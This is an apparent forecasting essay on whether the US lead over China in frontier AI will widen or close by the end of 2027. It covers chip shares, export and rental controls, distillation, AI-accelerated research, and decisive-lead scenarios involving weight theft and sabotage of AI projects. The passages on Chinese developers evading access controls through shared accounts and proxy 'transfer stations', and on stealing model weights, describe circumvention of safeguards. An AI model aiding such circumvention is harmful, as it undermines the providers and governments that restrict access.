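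*Why America Wins*, written in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an example of how China could narrow the gap by concentrating its compute. In the example, the United States has 75% of the world's advanced chips and China has 15%, a ratio of five to one. China then puts two-thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world total, into one national project. American compute stays divided among competing companies, so the largest American project has 15% to 20% of the world total, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

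The arithmetic is right, but each of its assumptions now seems too favorable to China. One assumption is that China starts pooling its chips in 2026. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a planned national network to share computing resources, but also reports that the government has allocated chips inefficiently. In December 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly held large stockpiles of Nvidia chips while smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot faced shortages, which suggests that the government was not pooling the country's supply.

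Pooling Chinese compute on paper would not create a single large computer, because it is a mix of Huawei and Nvidia chips spread across many sites, some of them abroad. Frontier training needs large clusters, and the Chinese site at Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

American compute can also become more concentrated without any government plan. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share of the world total would rise from 10–15% at the end of 2025 to 18–27% at the end of 2027.

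The United States also has more compute in reserve. If the five leading developers use less than half of the world's compute and the United States hosts 72%, then at least 22% of the world total is in the United States but outside those developers' frontier work. That is about twice China's share. Most of it is used commercially, so diverting it would be expensive, but a government could try if it believed it was in a decisive race.

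More compute does not translate directly into a longer lead. IFP estimates that the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year, so an advantage of that size equals roughly two years of growth. But IFP puts Chinese models only about six and a half months behind, and attributes the smaller gap partly to distillation.

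### How far the shares can move by the end of 2027

National shares can change within a year or two because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. If the world total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 120 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and chips sold after June 2026 will make up about three-quarters of it.

The American share by location would fall below 70% only if the United States received less than about 69% of those new chips. It received 72% of new compute in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, so this would take a clear reversal. Slower worldwide growth would hardly change the 69% threshold. If the United States keeps receiving 78%, its overall share will reach about 76%.

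China's share is more likely to fall than to rise. IFP expects the compute available to China to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. That would be about 7% of the projected world total, down from 12%. IFP made this forecast before the United States restricted overseas rentals in November, so China's share could be lower still. It would hold steady only if growth in the world total slowed to a factor of about 1.7 a year.

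Spending also favors the United States. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's major players. The AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If that still holds, the spending ratio of 7.5 to 1 implies a ratio of about 12 to 1 in computing power.

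China's government has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres with 80% domestic chips. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, gives a projected date of 2028 and warns that chip production could hold the plan back. Large chip imports would raise China's share of computing power sooner. CFR considered a case in which the United States exports three million H200s to China. Each is worth about one H100-equivalent, so they would add two to three percentage points to China's share at the end of 2027. That would matter a great deal to Chinese developers, but China would still have only about a tenth of the world's compute.

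A falling share would also make pooling compute less effective. If China could use 7% of the world's compute and put two-thirds of it into one project, that project would have about 5%. An American leader with 15% to 20% would have three to four times as much, compared with 1.5 to 2 times in the AI Futures Project's example.

New data centres in third countries are more likely than new Chinese ones to reduce the US share from 70%, but most of the largest will come too late to affect it by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned clusters dates the biggest phases in Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and France to 2028 or later. One exception is a site in India that Reliance Industries planned for 2027, which would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 1% of the world total.

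## What could widen or close the gap by the end of 2027

China has kept its best models within months of the best American ones despite far less computing power for training, partly through distillation, shared ideas and rented foreign chips. In autumn 2026, the US government restricted the rentals, and American companies got better at blocking distillation. Both changes should widen the gap in 2027, although other factors could offset them.

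### Access to foreign chips

The US loosened its chip export rules before tightening them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped sales to many countries. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration kept the controls on sales to China and warned foreign companies they could be put on a trade blacklist for training Chinese customers' models if those models might serve military intelligence.

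The next change opened a legal route into China for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming it would refuse licences for these chips and, from 15 January 2026, judged each application separately. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists conditions that include adequate US supply, independent American testing, and checks on who will use the chips.

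Beijing also influences how many chips China imports. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that in August 2025 it warned Chinese firms to avoid the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for them. If China did import three million H200s, the case CFR considered, it would have about a third more compute at the end of 2027 than IFP forecast. That equals a little over two months of growth at the recent pace of the largest training runs. The effect on the lag would be smaller if companies used many of the chips to serve customers.

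Smuggling has mattered more than licensed sales, at least until 2026. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Its trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 per H100-equivalent, $3 billion would buy 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Most smuggled chips therefore probably took other routes. Tighter enforcement reduces new supply but does not affect chips already in China, so it would widen the gap slowly.

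Renting chips was the third route, and it was legal for a long time. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this on 31 May. But a Chinese developer could still rent chips from an owner in, say, Malaysia. Data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could also keep using them for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

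A new rule, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), restricted renting from 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so customers can't stay under the limit by splitting their work between them. The rule can also cover chips that a data centre installed years ago, if it starts using them to provide such access.

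BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), so China may not lose much of its existing rented compute before late February. New supply fell sooner because the rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four Asian countries. This should also make smuggling through Malaysia harder.

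If China lost all its rented chips and could not replace them, it would lose about a third of its frontier training compute. At the usual growth rate for training runs, this equals a one-off setback of about three months. The estimate treats compute as translating directly into capability, but the small measured lag gives reason to doubt that. It is also an average across developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

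Chinese developers would also struggle to outbid others for the remaining chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

### The delayed releases

The first evidence of how the restrictions affect Chinese models came in a Reuters story on 26 November, reprinted by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better defences against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new limits on computing could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

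Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. In that case, Kimi K4 might not arrive until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe, but the new rule applies there too.

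These reports rely on unnamed people, and Moonshot's longer interval depends on a complete cut-off. They concern only two companies, while the national lag depends on China's best model from any company. Z.ai's delay may not affect that lag at all, because GLM-5.3, its best downloadable model in October, scored well below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but which Z.ai says performs like a model with two to three trillion. If that is true, Z.ai has lost less than the delay suggests, since GLM-5.5 was to have about three trillion.

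Moonshot's delay would matter more, because K3.1 Pro leads the Chinese models on the Progress Index. It was about two months behind when it came out in October. If no Chinese developer releases a better model before K4 arrives at the end of June 2027, the lag will reach about ten months before K4 reduces it. The lag would be twelve months on 31 December only if K4 were six months behind when it came out and no better Chinese model appeared in the second half of the year.

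When DeepSeek missed a planned May 2025 release of its R2 model because it could not train it on Huawei's chips, other Chinese developers filled the gap. By August, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's K2 ranked among the world's best open models, as eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* reports. But the chip problem affected only DeepSeek, while the new rule affects every Chinese developer that rents computing power abroad.

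Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA also interviewed, expects the gap to widen at first. He thinks the switch to domestic chips could later make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions, but that benefit is unlikely to come before 2028 because Huawei's output is small.

### Distillation

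A flagship model needs a large pre-training run, but between these runs developers can improve an existing model through post-training. Distillation is useful mainly during post-training. The follower sends a stronger model thousands or millions of tasks, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It gains most if it can also collect the stronger model's written reasoning, which shows how to reach the answers.

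On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. The alleged methods include shared premium accounts and "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide where a request comes from.

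According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also say that DeepSeek used outputs from American models to help train V3 and R1, and that its reported $5.6 million training cost leaves out the real value of those outputs. They accuse Z.ai of using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning by mid-2026.

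Anthropic made its own accusation that month, reporting nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. OpenAI has linked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said that distillation was common practice worldwide, including in the United States. A Fudan University analysis describes the US campaign as an extension of older American complaints about stolen intellectual property and predicts that later controls will target models and algorithms more directly. Moonshot had said in July that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

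The American companies and agencies stand to gain from the accusation, but other evidence supports its basic claim. Reuters journalists concluded from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements that Chinese models train on the outputs of American ones, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Moonshot's statement could still be true, since a company can distil and still get most of its improvement from a better architecture.

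It is harder to say how much distillation helps. Billions of tokens are very few compared with the trillions that developers use in pre-training, but a growing share of models' improvement comes from post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. A lagging developer that can copy some of the results needs less compute for post-training.

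The only explicit forecast of the effect is from Tom's Hardware, which reports that stronger defences could increase the lag from between three and six months to about nine months. An effect of that size is consistent with IFP's figures, which put the lag about a year and a half shorter than the American advantage in training compute would suggest. But shared ideas and efficient engineering probably explain some of that difference, and American companies dividing their compute among many projects may explain some too. Blocking distillation would therefore remove only part of the difference.

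Providers can block suspicious accounts, give them less detailed reasoning, or secretly send their requests to weaker models. One of Reuters' sources said such defences had already slowed Moonshot, but that the company had switched to distilling from Google's and Meta's models. This ability to switch is a serious weakness in the nine-month forecast. If Google's best model is only slightly behind Anthropic's, a Chinese developer loses little by distilling from Google's instead, so the defences must work at every leading American company.

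Distillation helps to explain why China's lag is short, but it does not rule out a Chinese lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China "can never get ahead" because it distils. A developer that only distils will struggle to surpass the model it distils from, but Chinese companies also do original research, and the same model can learn one skill through distillation and another independently.

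### The spread of ideas

Followers also save time by learning which methods work. When a company publishes a paper or loses a researcher to a rival, others can skip many of the failed experiments behind its results. American and Chinese developers can learn from each other this way. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that scientists around the world knew some of DeepSeek's methods before R1 made the company famous. One expert told DW that publishing a model's weights helps Chinese companies because outsiders can then test and improve the model. But American developers can study the same weights.

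This flow has generally kept the countries close, but it may be weakening. When the research nonprofit METR reported in November on the pace of Anthropic's work, Anthropic removed details about what was speeding it up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing them would risk giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In July, Chinese officials also discussed export limits or licences for advanced Chinese models, possibly including open-weight ones, as RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports.

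If both sides keep more secrets, the United States should benefit, because it currently has more compute and runs more experiments. But methods that are already public will remain public, and researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, so secrecy that began in autumn 2026 may have only a small effect by the end of 2027.

### Talent, electricity and data

Qian argues that China's apparent advantages in these three inputs will not change the frontier soon. In Qian's view, Americans who fear a Chinese surge mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capability, and a few examples for the general picture.

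Qian points to the small number of researchers returning to China and the small size of Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. A shortage of chips also makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers by limiting their freedom to try new ideas.

The argument about data is that China is short of both raw text and post-training material. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and much of what people write in Chinese is on closed platforms such as WeChat, whose owners have little incentive to share it with rivals. Post-training needs specialised tasks and examples instead of raw text, and the Chinese industry that produces them is at an early stage. Qian accepts that cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips.

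The best argument against Qian is that outsiders may not see an important change until it has happened. JPMorganChase notes that governments and companies in both countries have little incentive to disclose progress or constraints, which is why R1 surprised most American observers. National averages can also hide the few exceptional researchers a frontier laboratory needs, so Yang Zhilin's return to China may matter more than the decisions of dozens of typical researchers. DeepSeek's small staff could even count in China's favour, because it shows how much a small team can do.

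By Qian's figures, Chinese-origin researchers make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States. If American immigration policy or security investigations drove many of them out, China could gain talent without having to outbid American companies.

These objections justify more uncertainty about China's position, but they don't show that it is stronger than it looks. Secrecy can hide a failed training run as easily as a successful one. A researcher who moved to Beijing in early 2027 would still need time and chips to build a new model. Qian is probably right about the next thirteen months, even if talent turns out to matter more over the next decade.

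### American decisions to slow down

American companies could also shorten their own lead by slowing development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

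Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, since a longer delay would let Chinese projects overtake them. He therefore combined his proposal to pace AI development with calls for restrictions on chips and distillation and for better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called for legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI self-improvement.

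Anthropic also acted alone when it postponed the pre-training of its latest model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

The delay to American models will take a long time to shorten China's lag in months. Suppose an American model due on 1 May 2027 comes out in mid-June instead, and a Chinese model matches it on 1 November. The lag on that day would be four and a half months instead of six. Before November, the delay would not change the lag, because American models reached every earlier level on schedule.

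A six-week reduction is close to the most this delay could cause. If OpenAI or Google reached the same level in May, the American frontier would not be delayed. Anthropic might also release models it had already trained. A Chinese developer that relied on distilling the delayed model would have to wait for it too.

An industry-wide slowdown would have more effect but looks unlikely in this period. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The response from China was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times describing the proposal as an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony".

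Some writers think America has room to be more cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at ten times China's. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and supports three bills that Amodei favours as ways to restrain China. Their view is plausible for delays of weeks, but a six-month delay at every American laboratory would use up most or all of the lead that most testers measure.

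Governments can also limit who may use a finished model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, RANE reports. American companies already barred Chinese users through geographic restrictions, so the order's direct effect on China was probably small. It could still have made distillation harder by leaving Chinese developers fewer foreign accounts with which to conceal their access. Moonshot released K3 five weeks later, too soon to show whether the order had hindered its development.

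If American companies keep their strongest models private, China will look closer because the best public American model will be weaker. But the real gap may later widen, because Chinese developers will also have a weaker model to learn from. Anyone writing a forecast question should specify whether a model that only Americans or selected partners can use counts as released.

### AI that speeds up AI research

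American companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

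Staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Measured progress increased much less, which suggests that they overestimated or that other parts of the work still limit the pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

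A simple model shows what a faster leader would do to the lag. Suppose both countries have been improving at the same pace, with the follower L months behind. The leader then speeds up to m times that pace while the follower keeps to the old one. After t months, the lag is

t − (t − L) / m

as long as t is greater than L. Until then the lag stays at L, because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached before it sped up. Starting from a six-month lag, an advantage of 1.9 would increase the lag to 9.3 months after thirteen months. At 2.8, the top of METR's interval, it would be 10.5. To reach twelve months, the leader would have to improve about seven times as fast as the follower.

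The same formula gives reason to doubt that the overall American lead has grown as much as METR's figure implies. If the lag was seven months when Anthropic sped up in October 2025, and China kept its old pace, the lag should now be about ten months, but most recent estimates are lower. Chinese developers may have sped up too, since they can use AI for research and learn from better American models. Much of the American acceleration may also be in unreleased models. METR examined three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, and Zvi notes that the acceleration is clear only when these are included.

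If AI research tools doubled the pace of progress in both countries, a six-month lag would eventually shrink to three months, even though the difference in capability stayed the same. The tools therefore increase a lead only if the leader gains more from them. The United States probably will gain more, because it has the strongest models and far more compute to run them. This effect could become the largest cause of a wider gap in 2027, but its size is much less certain than the effect of losing rented chips.

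### Rare shocks

**A crisis over Taiwan** would disrupt the factories that make almost all leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate uses trade between industries and covers the whole economy, so it may not apply to frontier AI. The United States would lose more new compute than China because it receives most new AI chips, and Huawei could continue to make chips domestically. But the United States would keep its much larger stock of existing chips. New chips also take months to install, so a crisis in late 2027 would barely affect the models available that December.

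A crisis in the Gulf would be a smaller threat. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long disruption in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and reduce Gulf investment in AI, but would probably not derail the growth of compute.

**Theft of model weights** could close the gap almost immediately. A Chinese group that copied the weights of the best American model could run it on its own chips, and stealing an unreleased model could put China ahead of the best public models. The group would still need its own compute and expertise to build the next model, so its advantage would shrink unless it learned enough from the stolen one to keep up. It might also keep the theft secret, and then public rankings would not change.

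**An agreement between Washington and Beijing** could widen or narrow the gap. Mutual limits on training would slow both countries, while a trade deal that included better chips would help China catch up. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline would not limit training, and stronger commitments would need ways to check compliance. The two governments have little time to negotiate and apply such commitments before the end of 2027.

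The table assumes that each cause acts alone. The sizes are rough and should not be added, because several causes affect the same training runs.

| Cause | Effect on the gap | Likely size by the end of 2027 | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200 sales | Closes it | About two months if China imports three million | Several months after delivery |
| Less smuggling | Widens it | Small | Mid-2027 |
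| Limits on overseas rentals | Widens it | About three months if China loses all of them | After 17 February 2027 |
| Stronger defences against distillation | Widens it | Up to three to six months | Already acting |
| Spread of ideas | Closes it, but less if secrecy increases | Not measured | Continuous |
| Talent, electricity and data | Closes it slightly | Small | Probably after 2027 |
| Anthropic's training delay | Closes it | At most about six weeks | Late 2027 |
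| Limits on releasing American models | Closes the public gap first, and may widen it later | Up to the length of the delay | Immediate |
| AI that speeds up research | Widens it if America gains more | About three months at a 1.9-fold advantage | Mid-2027 |
| Taiwan crisis | Unclear | Small if it begins late in 2027 | Months after shipments stop |
| Theft of American weights | Closes it | Up to the whole lag | When the thief can run the model |
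| US–China agreement | Depends on its terms | Probably small | Late 2027 |

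## Whether a lead can make other countries strategically irrelevant

Few of the causes that could widen or close the gap would move it by more than a few months before the end of 2027. Some people think a few months could still settle the contest. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, according to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*. The most careful argument for this view relies on AI speeding up its own development:

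1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress in AI becomes several times faster.
3. Rivals get the same speed-up late, so a lead of months grows into a lead of several generations of models.
4. That lead produces military, cyber or economic power that rivals cannot answer.
5. The leader uses this power before its rivals catch up.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 33%. The argument would apply equally to a Chinese lead.

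### What a speed-up does to a seven-month lead

Suppose one country is seven months ahead and then automates its research, so that it makes five months of ordinary progress every month. The follower continues at the ordinary pace and takes seven months to reach the level at which the leader sped up. By then the leader is 35 months of ordinary progress ahead. For comparison, the best models 35 months before December 2026 were versions of GPT-4.

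If the follower now gets the same speed-up, it will cover those 35 months of progress in seven. Its lag is still seven months, so a forecast question about the lag would have the same answer, even though the capability gap is five times as large.

The follower may not have to wait that long for the speed-up. If it waits d months, the gap settles at

L + (m − 1)d

months of ordinary progress, where L is the original lead in months and m is the speed-up. The table gives the result for a seven-month lead.

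| Speed-up | Follower gets it at once | After 3 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 times | 7 | 19 | 35 |
| 25 times | 7 | 79 | 175 |

METR estimated that work at Anthropic had recently sped up by a factor of 1.9. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a factor of 25 for AI systems far beyond today's. At a fivefold speed-up, the leader's advantage grows by four months of normal progress for each month that a follower goes without the same speed-up.

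### How much faster research could go

The speed-up that METR measured may soon grow. Anthropic wrote in a revised securities filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to thezvi's *AI #193*. Companies list possible events in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weaker than a forecast.

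Computing power is the main limit on how much AI can speed up AI research. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a larger workforce has to share the same chips. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI multiplies the research workforce by 1,000 and every AI worker is as productive as the best human researchers, and found that progress became only 25 times faster. The group also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, which suggests the company finds chips more valuable than extra staff.

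These figures allow a rough check against METR's. If progress rises as a fixed power of the effective workforce, and a 1,000-fold workforce gives a 25-fold speed-up, the power is about 0.47. Anthropic's staff thought AI had made them about twelve times as productive, which by the same formula would speed up progress 3.2 times. METR measured a speed-up of 1.9 times. Either the staff overestimated their productivity gain or experiments limit progress more than the model assumes. Both possibilities make a 25-fold speed-up by the end of 2027 less likely.

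However, a shortage of chips would not necessarily help the follower, because it would slow everyone but slow countries with few chips the most. China can use about an eighth of the world's AI compute, so a Chinese laboratory with the same AI researchers as a US one could run fewer experiments.

The speed-up may also come too late for this forecast. The AI Futures Project expected the crucial period to fall in 2027 and 2028. It accepts that China will be in a strong position if the rapid phase does not begin until the 2030s.

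### How long rivals would have to wait

Ideas have usually reached competitors quickly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals American secrets and model weights and stays three to six months behind through 2028. The project therefore expects a lead to compound but doesn't expect the follower to fall far behind.

Leaks could become rarer once AI does the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that no human would then hold the important knowledge, so rivals would have no one to hire or recruit for it. The commenter also expects AI systems to be easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people.

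This is plausible for research methods but less so for finished models. As long as a company sells access to its best model, rivals can distil it. To stop that, the company would have to keep the model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and give up most of the income from it. People would also still run the data centres, and a spy could copy the weights without understanding the research.

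*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the broadest case against lasting leads. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against dropping safety rules to win an AI race. Dropping them makes sense only if the added speed creates a lasting lead, and Abiri thinks AI spreads too fast for that. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and on a mathematics test it fell from 24.3 to 1.6. The price of running a model of fixed capability fell 280-fold in about two years.

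Some of this evidence is weak. Models were approaching perfect scores on MMLU, so the gap in scores had to shrink regardless of what happened at the frontier, and the American lead did not disappear in the next two years. Falling prices help the leader reach new levels of capability as well as helping followers reach old ones cheaply. But Abiri is right that earlier leads lasted months, not decades, despite a large American advantage in chips and money.

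People who expect a decisive lead reply that those leads did not reinforce themselves, because a better chatbot in 2024 did little to help its developer build the next one, and that a model that does research would. Abiri's test results can't settle the matter because they all predate October 2025, when METR's acceleration begins. The 14 months since then are a better test, and most estimates of China's lag in that period are still eight months or less. However, a speed-up of 1.9 may be too small to detect in such noisy estimates.

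The Industrial Revolution is one historical example of a self-reinforcing lead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to that period, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest. Income per head in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*.

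That comparison supports the argument less than it seems to. A gap that grows fivefold in about 225 years needs a difference in growth of only 0.7 percentage points a year, which would be too small to notice over thirteen months. Britain also failed to keep its lead over countries with engineers, capital and functioning states. Germany and the United States adopted the same machines and overtook it in many industries, and China today is much more like Germany in 1870 than like Mali.

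### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could in theory become dominant by growing, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines this possibility, setting aside whether other countries would intervene by force. Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the country that starts first becomes ever larger relative to the others, even if they later follow the same path.

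In a simple model, a leader needs extremely fast growth to produce nearly all of two countries' joint output. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and a second country follows the same path one year later. The leader's economy is then 1 + g times the size of the follower's, where g is the leader's current annual growth rate. The leader is 3% larger at 3% growth and twice as large at 100%. To have 99% of their joint output, it must be 99 times as large, which requires a growth rate of 9,800% a year. With a lead of seven months, the required rate is almost 17,000%.

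Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to. It would probably have to limit trade, because goods, machines and knowledge sold abroad help other economies grow. If American companies built robot factories in Germany, for example, the German government could tax them.

The comment on leaks adds two conditions. The leader needs a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the rest of the world must not attack it or impose a severe embargo. The second condition is hard to meet when the leader depends on foreign chip suppliers. In any case, an economy can't grow by thousands of per cent a year without huge numbers of new factories, mines and power stations, and nobody can build those by the end of 2027.

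Even software spreads through an economy slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by AI's capabilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Current figures fit this view. Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, puts adoption among the 500 largest American companies at around half, with very low spending.

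In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rose by spreading general-purpose technologies across their economies, more than by inventing them first. The United States overtook Britain this way, by training large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use. If AI follows the pattern, a lead of several months in models will matter less than how well each country's factories and offices use them.

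People who think a lead could be decisive argue that a sufficiently capable AI would itself remove the obstacles to adoption, by redesigning workflows or running whole companies. But it could not easily get around regulators, unions or construction times. Slow adoption is a much stronger objection to economic dominance than to military or cyber dominance, because an intelligence agency could start using a better hacking model the day it arrives, while a hospital may take ten years to adopt a new tool.

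### Deterrence and sabotage

Nuclear weapons are the strongest obstacle to turning an AI lead into control over other countries. To disarm China, the United States would have to find and destroy submarines, silos and mobile launchers almost simultaneously. Better AI could help find them, but the United States could still lose several cities if it missed a handful of warheads, and no government can rehearse a full attack under real conditions. China could also respond to a growing American advantage by building more warheads or preparing to launch them at the first warning, neither of which requires frontier AI.

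A rival might act well before that point. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that states will sabotage any project that seems to be heading for dominance. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hope that the threat of sabotage alone will deter a reckless attempt. The possible measures range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres.

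A rival that wanted to sabotage the project would face at least two difficulties. First, it would have to notice the project in time, and satellites can detect large data centres but not the progress of the research inside them. In the fivefold example, a rival that took seven months to notice would already face a gap of 35 months. Second, it would have to be willing to attack. A missile strike on American soil could start the nuclear war that both countries want to avoid, so an American government might not believe the threat of a strike. Covert sabotage is a more credible threat but would probably only delay the project.

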